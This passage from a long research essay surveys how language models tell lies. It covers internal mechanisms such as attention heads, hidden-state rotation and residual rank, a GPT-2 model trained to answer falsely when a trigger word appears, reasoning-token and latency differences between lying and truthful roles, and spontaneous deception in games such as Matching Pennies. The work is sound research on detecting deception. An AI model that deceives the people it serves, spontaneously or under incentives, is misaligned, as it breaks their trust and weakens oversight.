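1. Around layer 10, the formatting tokens copy in information about the subject, "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they copy in the order to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token before the answer reads the combined result.

Qwen2.5-7B showed similar steps in somewhat later layers.

Attention in each layer is split among separate heads, each doing its own comparing and copying. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Huan and colleagues found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head whose removal along with the first reduced it most, and so on. With 12 heads disabled, the model gave false answers about as often as it did by ordinary error. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when honest and almost always lied about when told to.

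To lie, models reuse compute already available at these tokens, but in one sense a lie still needs more of it than a true answer does. The interventions reduced the network's capacity, much as remembering eight letters reduces a person's, and this made models worse at lying but not at answering truthfully. The result is cleaner than what psychologists found in people, whose true answers also slowed down under load.

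However, the honest prompts only asked the question, while the lying prompts added an instruction to lie, which the network had to combine with the subject. An instruction to name the country's largest city instead of its capital might require the same step. Without a control like that, we can't tell whether these layers and heads are specific to lying or handle any instruction that changes the usual answer.

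### Turning a known answer around

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, came closer to such a control. At each layer, they averaged a model's hidden states over true statements and over false ones, and computed the direction from one average to the other. They did this once for honest runs and once for runs in which the model was told to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were roughly the same in early layers, began to separate around layer 9, and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The pattern held for a wide range of wordings drawn from a set of 156 orders to lie. The network seems to sort statements by truth in the same way in both conditions, and then to reverse the result if it has been told to lie.

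The line between "left" and "right" turned in the same way in a task without any falsehood, where the model had to work out whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. But on questions where the model was wrong because it didn't know the answer, true and false statements were poorly separated and there was no stable line to turn. So the rotation isn't specific to lying, and seems to occur when the model transforms an answer it knows. This supports the idea that the truth is active while a model lies.

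Some of the measured difference comes from the instruction to lie rather than from lying itself. When the model was instructed to lie but answered truthfully, its hidden states still resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separated honest from lying prompts. They resembled those of honest answers only along another direction. Researchers who compare prompts without checking the answers could easily confuse the effect of the instruction with the effect of lying.

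The rotation also occurred in spontaneous lies, which the model told while playing roles such as a salesperson on commission. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of case by the paths that hidden states took through the layers. Guessing would be right a third of the time. After training on instructed lies, the classifier was right 90 percent of the time on instructed lies and 68 percent on the role-play scenarios. Instructed and spontaneous lies therefore seem to have much in common, but results from one kind don't fully carry over to the other.

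This happens at a fairly consistent depth. Long and colleagues found that deceptive and truthful prompts differed most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of the same Llama model, which overlap with the layers Huan and colleagues identified. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites work by Boxo and colleagues in which deception was easiest to detect in middle-to-late layers and much harder in the final third. But three of these four findings come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so they are better evidence about that model than about language models in general.

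Larger models may well differ. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. In a logit-lens analysis of three models, the peak excess in the middle layers fell from 127 percent in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to zero in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. If late settling follows the same trend, the effect that Dombrowski and Corlouer found in 7- and 13-billion-parameter models could be weak or absent in much larger ones.

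Pandey also gives a reason to doubt that models use separate heads for lying. In seven models, between 25 and 74 percent of the most important heads for sycophancy were also among the most important for instructed lying. Across a larger set of models, many of the same heads distinguished true statements from false ones. Silencing the shared heads in the small Gemma model raised its rate of false agreement from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, however, disabling heads made the model more truthful. The two experiments may have disabled different heads, or a model may use the same signal that a statement is wrong both to correct a user and to choose a lie.

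### Does a lie leave a more complicated hidden state?

The logit lens sees only what a hidden state implies about the next token. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a broader measure called residual rank. It starts from a table $H$ of hidden states at one layer, with a row for each token. A standard decomposition breaks the table down into independent patterns and gives each a strength, called a singular value $\sigma_i$. Residual rank is the share of the total strength left over after the $k$ strongest patterns:

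$$RR_k(H) = \frac{\sigma_{k+1} + \sigma_{k+2} + \cdots}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots}$$

For example, strengths of 6, 3 and 1 with $k = 1$ give a residual rank of $(3 + 1)/10 = 0.4$. Nyoma sets $k$ to 8, averages the result over all layers and interprets a high value as a sign of conflict, on the theory that a lying model represents both the truth and the lie.

To test whether wrong answers raise residual rank even without a lie, Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. A second copy learned only the wrong answers. In the smaller of two GPT-2 versions, residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the second copy, and 0.076 for honest answers. The larger version gave a similar result.

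This is a clever design, but only the lying condition contained the trigger, and a longer prompt can have a higher residual rank. A table can't have more independent patterns than it has rows, so an eight-token prompt always has a residual rank of zero when $k$ is 8, and each further token allows one more pattern. GPT-2's prompts were short questions, so the trigger's extra text could account for some or even most of the difference. The second copy may also have known some of the true answers from its original training.

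Nyoma then tested three ordinary chat models without further training. The prompt set up a story in which the true answer was wrong and told the model to stay in character. The comparison used only facts that the model got right when asked plainly but got wrong in the story.

| Model | Facts | Residual rank, honest | Residual rank, lie | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 0.160 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
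| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 34 | 0.117 | 0.300 | 2.6 |

Residual rank was higher for lies than for true answers on every fact in all three models. In the two larger models, honest mistakes fell between lies and true answers, at 0.227 and 0.198, so uncertainty seems to raise residual rank as well.

The story prompts were longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until the lengths matched. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with 20 geography facts, padding raised the honest value from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies. The value was still higher for the lie on all 20 facts. Length therefore explained about a quarter of the original gap.

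But padding only equalizes length. Repetitions of one word probably produce similar hidden states and add few new patterns, whereas instructions for a story contain many different words. A fairer control would use the same story and tell the model that the true answer is right. Nyoma's study comes closest to this with a bluffing game, in which the model had to make up its own lie to win. The honest version asked the model to help a teammate, in a prompt of nearly the same length. Lies again had a higher residual rank every time, but the test used only 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. This is the more persuasive result, though the two prompts still described different situations.

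The same study used the logit lens on GPT-2, with mixed results. In the upper layers, the top prediction changed more often during a lie than during an honest answer, and more often than when the second copy gave its wrong answers. This agrees with Dombrowski and Corlouer, and wrong answers alone can't explain the difference. However, the lens recovered the true answer from the middle layers of lying runs only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Nyoma attributes this to GPT-2's middle layers, which don't translate cleanly into words. Even so, the study failed to find the most direct evidence for the theory, which would be a true answer that is visible before the lie replaces it.

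### Interference when nobody is lying

Saying "Tuesday" when the record has "Thursday" resembles the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink color. Reading is so automatic that they have to hold back "red" to say "blue". Nobody says anything false in this task, so it shows how a model handles interference when no deception is involved.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the Stroop task to several commercial models. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91 percent of mismatched colors correctly in lists of 5 words, 57 percent in lists of 10 and 15 percent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was steady up to 20 words but fell to 24 percent at 40. Models from 2025, including GPT-5, did similarly badly. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that accuracy stayed excellent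 when words and colors matched, so list length alone doesn't explain the errors. The decline with length suggests that models may also struggle to keep up a long false story, since the truth stays in the context there too. But a model telling a false story doesn't have to deal with a new conflict at every word, and these models may have struggled partly because the lists were images.

*CogBattery* (2026) presented the task in text instead of images. Models' accuracy fell from 93 percent on matching items to 56 percent on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 98 to 93 percent. On mismatched items, models gave the word itself 38 percent of the time, about 33 percentage points more often than people did. Larger models made this error much less often, with an excess of about 9 points among those with at least 27 billion parameters.

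Interference can also occur when the answer is right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave 11 open models temporary definitions, such as a glossary in which "doctor" means "forest", and asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", and the tempting wrong answer was "hospital". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with no strong associations, such as "class". In one small Gemma model, "forest" was about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" in the control, but only about 3,000 times as likely with "doctor". The model would have chosen correctly either way, but the familiar meaning greatly reduced its margin. All 11 models showed some interference on average, and larger models tended to show less.

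Wang keeps both candidate answers the same and changes only whether the prompt brings up a strong competitor. In Wang's results, an honest answer that goes against a strong association also loses some of its lead over the competitor. This makes it harder to attribute the lower confidence of lies in Dombrowski and Corlouer's study to deception itself. A fair test would compare lies with honest answers that face equally strong competition.

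More computation, which for a standard language model means more reasoning tokens, may make this kind of conflict easier to resolve. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 4,410 tasks, including Stroop tasks, to 47 models that process both images and text, and found that more computation helped them resolve conflicts.

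## Do reasoning models think longer when they are told to lie?

A standard network can do more computation for an answer only by writing more tokens, so counting tokens is the most direct way to test whether lying takes more. This is fairly easy with reasoning models, because a researcher can ask the same question with and without an instruction to lie and compare the lengths of the reasoning traces without reading them. Morales and colleagues note that OpenAI withholds its models' raw traces from developers but reports exactly how many reasoning tokens each answer took.

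### Why count tokens instead of seconds?

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) counted reasoning tokens instead of timing models the way psychologists time people. A model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much work it puts into a problem, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

In one study, people and reasoning models worked on the same problems, of seven kinds, from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites the correlations for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which were 0.57 on average among problems of the same kind and 0.97 between people's average times and the model's average token counts for each kind. I put more weight on the 0.57, because the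 0.97 rests on seven points and it isn't very surprising that grid puzzles take both people and models longer than sums.

Hu and Wang repeated the comparison on six of the seven kinds with two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Within each kind, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. They also compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These results are useful here because GPT-OSS-120B is one of the models Morales and colleagues told to lie.

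The match doesn't hold everywhere. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it in problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, even after allowing for problem length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general link between people's response times and models' reasoning tokens. The match also weakens in models that learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that such models write longer traces largely regardless of how demanding the problem is. Hu and Wang report that the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

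A long trace can be a habit. Hu and Wang discuss a critique by Vankov and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces even for "2 + 2" and was hardly more accurate at higher effort settings. Hu and Wang found that those settings also barely changed the length of the traces. They conclude that a model learns during training how much to write for each type of problem and mostly keeps to that amount. Another critic, Dujmović (2026), argues that two systems can behave alike even if they work differently, as a bird and a car might.

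Whether models reason the way people do matters little for measuring computation, because each extra token takes an extra forward pass whatever its cause. It does matter for predicting how lying will affect the number of tokens. These experiments show that harder problems take more tokens, but none of them involved lying. A question about a shipping date doesn't get harder when the model has to answer it falsely, at least not in the way that a sum gets harder with more digits.

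An earlier comparison had the opposite result. At a 2024 hackathon, Siddharth and Rakesh Bakkireddy counted tokens in honest and deceptive responses from GPT-3.5-turbo and, according to Morales and colleagues, found fewer in the deceptive ones. But GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't write a reasoning trace, so they could count only the tokens in the visible answer. A false answer might be shorter simply because it contains less detail.

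### Three roles and 210 questions

Morales and colleagues avoided that problem by having models reason first and then answer with a single letter. They used 210 multiple-choice questions of three kinds: analytic questions about how a given rule applied to a case, descriptive questions about facts (such as how most people define fraud), and normative questions about what someone should do. Each kind included moral and non-moral topics.

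The models answered every question as a truth-teller, a liar and an indifferent speaker, and were told each time to think carefully, step by step. The researchers cleared the models' memory after each answer. They ran the whole set of questions many times and kept 20 rounds for Google's Gemma-4-e4b, 19 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b.

When told to tell the truth, the models chose the correct option at least 99.9 percent of the time, and when told to lie, they chose a wrong one 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers excluded answers that didn't follow the instruction. Since the models could clearly answer correctly, their false answers to analytic and descriptive questions are instructed lies in the usual sense. Normative questions are less clear, because an answer that contradicts a model's usual answer isn't exactly false.

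To compare the roles, Morales and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an average effect while letting questions differ from one another. For a response to question $q$ in role $c$, it amounts to

$$\log T = \beta_0 + \beta_c + u_q + v_{qc} + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\beta_c$ is the average effect of the role. The term $u_q$ lets trace length vary by question, $v_{qc}$ lets the role's effect vary by question, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs. Taking the logarithm keeps a few very long traces from dominating the result, and it means that differences between effects correspond to ratios of trace lengths. For GPT-OSS-120B, the truth-telling effect minus the lying effect is about −0.71, so a typical truthful trace was about half as long as a typical lying one ($e^{-0.71} \approx 0.49$).

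| Model | Truth compared with lying | Lying ÷ truth | Indifferent ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer tokens | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer tokens | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer tokens | 3.13 | 4.05 |

All three models used fewer tokens to tell the truth than to lie, but the gap varied widely. Gemma's 11 percent is close to what psychologists find in people. In the two-color experiment by Williams and colleagues, lies took 8 percent longer than truths. The comparison is loose because people's times include seeing the color and starting to speak. Still, Qwen wrote three times as much when lying, which looks more like following a longer procedure than briefly suppressing a truthful answer.

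Gemma's figure understates the difference because it covers only responses that had a reasoning trace. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4 percent of truth-telling responses but only 5.8 percent of lying ones. For a given question, the odds that it reasoned at all were about 23 times higher when it was lying. If we count skipped traces as zero tokens, a rough calculation suggests that lying took Gemma nearly 50 percent more reasoning tokens, rather than 11 percent more. The calculation is rough because the ratios in the table describe typical traces, while total computation depends on the mean, which includes the very long ones.

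In Gemma, the gap also depended on the kind of question. Among responses with a trace, lies took 22.7 percent more tokens than truths on analytic questions and 11.3 percent more on normative ones, with no clear difference on descriptive ones. The gap varied less in GPT-OSS-120B, whose lying traces were about twice as long as its truthful ones on both analytic and normative questions. The ratio stayed between 1.9 and 2.3 whether the topic was honesty, harm, fairness, rights or a non-moral one, so moral subject matter doesn't seem to explain the longer traces.

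These are good results for a first experiment. The same questions appear in every role, so difficulty can't explain the gap, and the direction is the same in models from three companies. But the researchers tested only three models, none of them near the frontier in late 2026. Gemma and Qwen are also small, and the researchers ran compressed copies of both. The ratios range from 1.1 to 3.1, so they are a poor basis for guessing the figure for any other model.

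### Why did indifference take so many tokens?

Morales and colleagues predicted that models would use the fewest tokens when playing an indifferent speaker, even fewer than when telling the truth, because an indifferent speaker doesn't need to keep track of the truth. But Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B used about as many tokens in this role as when lying, and Qwen used 29 percent more.

This weakens the case that lying takes extra computation because the model has to suppress the truth. If a role that doesn't require suppression produces traces just as long, long traces aren't good evidence of suppression.

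The defense that the indifferent role failed works best for Gemma, which mostly gave false answers in that role and so would be expected to use about as many tokens as a liar. It works less well for the other two models. GPT-OSS-120B was right 76 percent of the time when indifferent. If each of its true answers had taken as many tokens as a truth-teller's, and each false one as many as a liar's, its typical trace would have been about 19 percent longer than a truth-teller's. It was actually 107 percent longer. Qwen was right 41 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives a trace about twice as long as a truth-teller's, but its actual trace was four times as long.

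In these two models, something other than giving a false answer must have lengthened the traces. Having to decide whether to tell the truth is a likely cause. Williams and colleagues found something similar in people, who told the truth more slowly when they could choose whether to lie. Morales and colleagues could test this with their existing data by comparing the traces for the indifferent role's true and false answers. If they are equally long, the extra tokens probably come from deciding. If the traces for false answers are much longer, giving a false answer does add length.

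The instructions also conflicted for the indifferent speaker, who doesn't care what is true but was told to think carefully about every question. GPT-OSS-120B discussed this conflict in part of a trace. Some of the extra length may therefore come from the conflict, which the truth-teller and the liar didn't face.

### What do the models write when they lie?

The traces suggest four explanations for the extra tokens. Morales and colleagues quote examples of each but didn't count how often each appears, so the examples show only that each one occurs.

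In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B identified D as the correct answer and then concluded that it had to give "a false answer, i.e., not D." Gemma also found the truth first and then applied the rule for liars. This order fits the human theory, in which the truth comes first. But it looks more like following a two-step rule than holding back an impulse to tell the truth, and the added step is only about a sentence long.

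An extra sentence also doesn't explain why Gemma's gap was larger on analytic questions. Morales and colleagues think descriptive questions needed too few steps of inference to bring out a difference. But if the traces for these simple questions are short, one extra sentence should make up a larger share of them. It seems more likely that on analytic questions Gemma had to go back to the rule when lying and check that its chosen option was false. Gemma made such checks before some of its false answers, while the truth-telling trace that Morales and colleagues quote for comparison went straight to the output.

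**Choosing a false answer.** A model told to lie on a four-option question can choose among three false answers, while a truthful model has only one acceptable answer. In one trace, Gemma wrote that it would pick A arbitrarily, then considered the other false options and settled on D. In other traces, models ranked the false options, with Gemma looking for the most sweeping falsehood and Qwen for a plausible one. Choosing a plausible lie comes closest to what we ordinarily call deception, though there was nobody to deceive here.

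People were also slower when they had more than one false color to choose from. An indifferent speaker can pick any of the four options, so choosing could help explain why that role took so many tokens. It probably can't explain why Qwen used 29 percent more tokens in that role than when lying, because a liar already has three options. A test with only two options would leave just one false answer. If lies still took twice as many tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, choosing couldn't be the main reason.

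The liar and indifferent-speaker roles take more interpreting than the truth-teller's, which hardly needs any. In the liar role, Qwen spent part of one trace working out whether it should select a false option or whether the role was "just a constraint on the content". In the indifferent role, it had to work out whether the role meant answering correctly or just saying something.

I think this is the best explanation for the long indifferent traces in Qwen and GPT-OSS-120B, and it probably accounts for a good part of the lying gap too. It can't be the full explanation, because Gemma's lying traces were hardly longer on descriptive questions, even though it had the same role. But the experiment made the role require as much reasoning as possible, because the researchers cleared the models' memory after every answer and a model had to interpret its instructions from scratch each time. In a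 conversation, it might do so only once.

**Going against honesty training.** Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so an order to lie conflicts with their training. One of Qwen's traces raised the possibility that the liar role was a test of whether it would break its safety guidelines. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models choose honesty more often when they reason before answering, and more often still when they reason for longer. Morales and colleagues take this to mean that honesty is a stable default and that a model needs extra reasoning to depart from it.

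That is plausible, but the finding could also count against using trace length as a sign of lying. If longer reasoning makes a model more honest, the longest traces might end in true answers when the model is free to choose. This problem doesn't arise with instructed lies, because the model has already been told whether to lie, so claims about spontaneous lies need separate evidence.

All four explanations can apply to a single trace. Morales and colleagues saved the text of the traces and suggest using another model to analyze them. That model could sort the sentences by whether they involve finding the truth, choosing a falsehood, interpreting the role or considering the rules, and then count the tokens in each group. The counts would at least show what the models write about, even if the traces don't accurately describe what happens inside the models.

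Another control would be an equally odd but honest role, such as "a reformed liar who now always says what is true". This prompt also mentions lying, needs some interpretation and may look like a test, but it leaves the model with only one acceptable answer and nothing to hold back. If this role produced traces as long as the liar's, it would be hard to attribute the length of the liar's traces to the falsehood.

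The freight case avoids some of these difficulties. The model doesn't have to choose a false day because the briefing gives one, and "insist that it left on Tuesday" is an ordinary instruction that needs little interpretation. So I expect a smaller gap on the first question than in this experiment. The model would still have to choose a false answer to questions the briefing doesn't cover, such as who signed for the goods.

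### Do lies need the extra tokens?

A model that uses more tokens doesn't necessarily need them. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Using probes on the hidden states to detect this and stop the trace early cut token use by up to 68 percent with little loss of accuracy. A model told to lie might likewise settle on its false answer early and then write several more paragraphs about its role.

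Those paragraphs would still be extra computation, but they would be weak evidence of how hard it is to lie. To find out how many tokens a lie needs, researchers could cut traces off at different lengths and see when the model stops giving false answers. If a model limited to 50 tokens could still tell the truth but could no longer lie, that would be much stronger evidence that lying is harder than the length of an unrestricted trace.

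Models can also produce long traces when they make honest mistakes. *BARREL* (2025) gave five models multiple-choice questions and found that wrong answers took more tokens than right ones in all of them, from 33 percent more in DeepSeek-R1 to 137 percent more in QwQ-32B. The models had not been asked to lie, and they probably wrote more because the questions they got wrong were harder for them. The comparison by Morales and colleagues is cleaner because it uses the same questions in every role and the models knew the answers. Still, ordinary uncertainty can double the length of a trace, so a long trace on its own is weak evidence of a lie.

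Some kinds of dishonesty don't seem to lengthen a trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models whose answers had been swayed by a hint. Some acknowledged the hint in the trace but left it out of the visible answer, and their traces were about as long as those of models that mentioned it in the visible answer. Omission may take less work than fabrication because the model doesn't have to choose a false answer.

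### Does a lie take longer to arrive?

A customer of the freight company can't count the model's reasoning tokens, but can see how long the answer takes. Response time is roughly

$$T_{\text{response}} \approx T_{\text{first}} + n\,t$$

where $T_{\text{first}}$ is the wait for the first token, $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes, including the reasoning trace, and $t$ is the time per token. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, explain why the second term usually dominates. The computer can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to generate new ones in sequence.

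Suppose the honest copy of the freight model writes 400 tokens at 100 tokens per second. Its answer takes 4 seconds, plus the short wait at the start. If the lying copy writes 200 more tokens, its answer takes 2 seconds longer. That is about 17 times the 115 milliseconds that lying adds to a human's response on average, and long enough to notice without timing it.

Response time is a close substitute for token count when researchers run a model on their own computer, but a weaker one when they use a company's service. Morales and colleagues found a rank correlation between response time and reasoning tokens of 0.972 for Gemma and above 0.999 for Qwen, which they ran locally, but 0.783 for GPT-OSS-120B, which they ran through the hosting company Groq. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast with models that don't write a separate reasoning trace. The correlation between response time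 and output tokens was at least 0.987 on their own machine, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. Squaring that last figure shows that token count accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's response time.

These two studies aren't directly comparable. A correlation tends to be weaker when token counts vary less, and they probably vary less in GPT-4o's short explanations than in reasoning traces. So the correlation may be higher than 0.370 for a reasoning model, although a remote service still adds several kinds of noise.

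The most obvious is server load. A busy server may keep a request waiting before it starts, and then generate tokens more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's time per token could more than double, even with extreme outliers removed, while network delay varied by only about 30 percent. In the freight example, the honest answer would take 8 seconds on a busy server generating 50 tokens per second, while the lie, though 50 percent longer, would take 6 seconds at a quiet moment.

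Batching is one reason the speed varies. To use its hardware efficiently, a server runs many customers' conversations through the network together, and each forward pass produces one token for every conversation in the batch. Requests can join or leave the batch after any pass. The freight model's answer still takes one pass per token, but the duration of each pass depends partly on the other requests in the batch. Zhang and colleagues expect time to still rise in proportion to tokens under batching, but with more noise. They ran their own models on one request at a time, so their local correlations don't include this effect.

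Speculative decoding can make token count an even less reliable guide to time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those it accepts, so predictable text is generated faster than surprising text. If the lying copy's 200 extra tokens are stock phrases about its instructions, and each pass yields four tokens, they take about 50 passes instead of 200. The extra delay could then be closer to half a second than two seconds. A trace full of unexpected choices would speed up much less.

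Researchers can remove some of this noise. Zhang and colleagues checked how fast the GPT-4o service was running by sending their own requests at about the same time as the ones they wanted to measure. After correcting for that speed, they could use response time alone to infer which of two labels GPT-4o had given a text. They were right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This worked because GPT-4o's explanations for one label tended to be longer. The same correction could help researchers compare lies with truths, though detecting a single lie would be much harder.

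There is very little direct evidence on whether lies take models longer. The only comparison of response times appears to be the hackathon project on GPT-3.5-turbo. Kran and Vaidheeswaran's summary of the event, *Finding Deception in Language Models* (2024), reports that the team used 300 prompts, collected 1,200 responses, and found longer response times for deceptive outputs, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with the lower token count that Morales and colleagues report for the same project, since fewer tokens should take less time. Server load might explain the slower responses, especially if the team collected the honest and deceptive ones at different times, so I wouldn't put much weight on the result.

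Morales and colleagues can answer the question better because they recorded the response time for every answer and randomized the order of the roles, partly to keep changes in network and hardware load from favoring one role. They report how time relates to token count, but not how much longer the lies took. Qwen's response times followed its token counts almost perfectly, so its lies must typically have taken much longer than its truths on the same computer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap in token counts is large enough that the average times probably differed too, despite the noise, but this is an inference.

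Such a test would also need to separate lies from honest mistakes, because some models take longer on questions they get wrong. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six models on multiple-choice questions about oral and maxillofacial surgery. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 when it was right, and three other models were also slower when they were wrong. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, took 0.2 seconds in both cases.

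## Do reasoning models think longer when nobody told them to lie?

Suppose the freight company never tells its model to say Tuesday. The briefing gives the true date, Thursday, and adds that the model's rating drops whenever a customer asks for a refund. If the model says Tuesday anyway, it has told a spontaneous lie.

Spontaneous lies matter more than instructed ones because a company that wants an honest model won't order it to lie. Studying them also avoids a problem with the experiment by Morales and colleagues, where an order to lie made traces up to three times as long. Part of that extra length probably came from working out what an odd role required, which a model that lies without being told to doesn't have to do.

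When nobody tells a model to lie, researchers can't control which of its answers are false, so whatever led it to lie may also have led it to write more.

Results from instructed lies only partly carry over to spontaneous ones, as Yang and colleagues found. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive. In each setting, Luikham computed the direction from honest to deceptive hidden states. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were right 98 percent of the time on instructed deception, and probes trained on instructed deception were right 89 percent of the time on spontaneous deception. When the probes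 trained on instructed deception also had to tell fabrication from omission, they recognized only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications.

Instructed and spontaneous lies may also form at different times. In the experiments by Huan and colleagues, an instructed lie formed at the formatting tokens before the answer. At the last token before a spontaneous answer, Luikham's probe was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A simple probe can miss a signal, and Luikham's result comes from one model without a reasoning trace. Still, if a spontaneous lie often forms only once the model starts writing, the written trace is a sensible place to look for it.

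### Games that reward a false message

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in short games against another player. In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model secretly picks A or B and sends the other player a message in its own words. Then the other player picks. If the picks match, the model gets 20 points; otherwise the other player does. The prompt told the model to earn as many points as it could and didn't mention deception.

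A model that has picked A does badly if it admits this, because a trusting opponent will then pick B. If the model claims to have picked B, the opponent picks A and the model wins. The model's real pick is in its context, so it has the information to answer truthfully.

The comparison conditions were a cooperative game, a game where every payoff was zero, and a version of Matching Pennies where the opponent chose a move before receiving the message. A fifth condition added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. Each model played 144 times per condition, and a person who couldn't see the condition sorted the messages by the move the model claimed.

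At least some of the models' false messages look like lies, because careless slips shouldn't depend on what a model could gain from them. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their move more often in Matching Pennies than in the game with no payoffs, and eleven misstated it more often when the message could still influence the opponent. The effect of payoffs remained significant after correction for multiple tests in only four models. In the cooperative game, models claimed the option with the higher joint reward while picking the safe one 244 times, and did the reverse only 66 times.

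Four of the models write reasoning traces: two sizes of GPT-OSS, Mistral's Magistral Small and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. All four wrote significantly more words when they went on to misstate their move. Taylor and Bergen used a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the traces by length and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test doesn't measure how large the difference in length is.

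They also made this comparison post hoc. Before collecting data, they had registered predictions about payoffs, turn order and the moral reminder, but not about trace length. Researchers who look at enough features of their data will find some differences by chance. But this difference appeared in all four models, which came from three companies, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the more serious question is what caused the difference.

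### Did harder decisions cause both the length and the lie?

A model has a lot to think about in Matching Pennies and almost nothing in a game with no payoffs. Many models also lied most in Matching Pennies, so this difference alone could make traces with lies longer on average.

Here is an invented example. A model writes 600 words in every round of Matching Pennies and 200 in every round without payoffs, whether or not it lies. It sends a false message in 72 of 144 rounds of Matching Pennies and in 7 of 144 rounds of the other game. Its average trace is then

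$$\frac{72 \times 600 + 7 \times 200}{79} \approx 565 \text{ words before a lie, and}$$

$$\frac{72 \times 600 + 137 \times 200}{209} \approx 338 \text{ words before a truth.}$$

Traces before lies are 67 percent longer, even though lying itself added no length. Taylor and Bergen compare traces by whether the message was true but don't report that comparison separately for each game, so differences between games could have produced their result in the same way.

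Difficulty could also vary within a game. A clever opponent who expects a lie will pick the opposite of what a trusting one would, so a model that always lies is as predictable as one that never does. The best strategy against such an opponent is to lie half the time, which is roughly the highest rate any model reached in Matching Pennies. A model that reasons this far ahead will write more than one that just reports its move, and will also lie more often. The extra text would then come from thinking about the opponent rather than from lying.

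Taylor and Bergen suggest another explanation, in which training to be honest conflicts with training to reason toward a goal, and the model "overthinks" the conflict. They counted words such as "mislead", "trick" and "pretend" in the traces. After adjusting for length, they found only mixed evidence that these words were more common before a false message. This is weak evidence against the idea that the extra text is mostly planning for the deception, but a word count can't show whether that text comes from a conflict over honesty or a long calculation of points.

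The existing data could narrow down the cause. A model picks its move before it writes its message. If the traces from the message turn of Matching Pennies were longer before lies than before truths, the choice of game couldn't explain the difference.

### Honest and deceptive traces from the same prompt

Another way to hold the situation constant is to run the same prompt many times. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, did this in five settings where deception is advantageous, including a card game, a used-car sale and a job negotiation. They kept the prompts that produced at least one honest and one deceptive trace. In the job negotiation, for example, a candidate might exaggerate an outside offer in one run but not in another.

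They then looked for the sentence at which a trace committed itself. They cut the trace after sentence $k$, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of endings that were deceptive, $\hat{p}(k)$. The effect of a single sentence is

$$\Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)$$

A jump of more than 0.3 toward deception counts as a deceptive turning point, and a drop of more than 0.3 counts as an honest one. Positions in the table run from 0 percent at the start of the trace to 100 percent at the end.

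| Model | Deceptive traces with a turning point | Average position | Honest traces with a turning point | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
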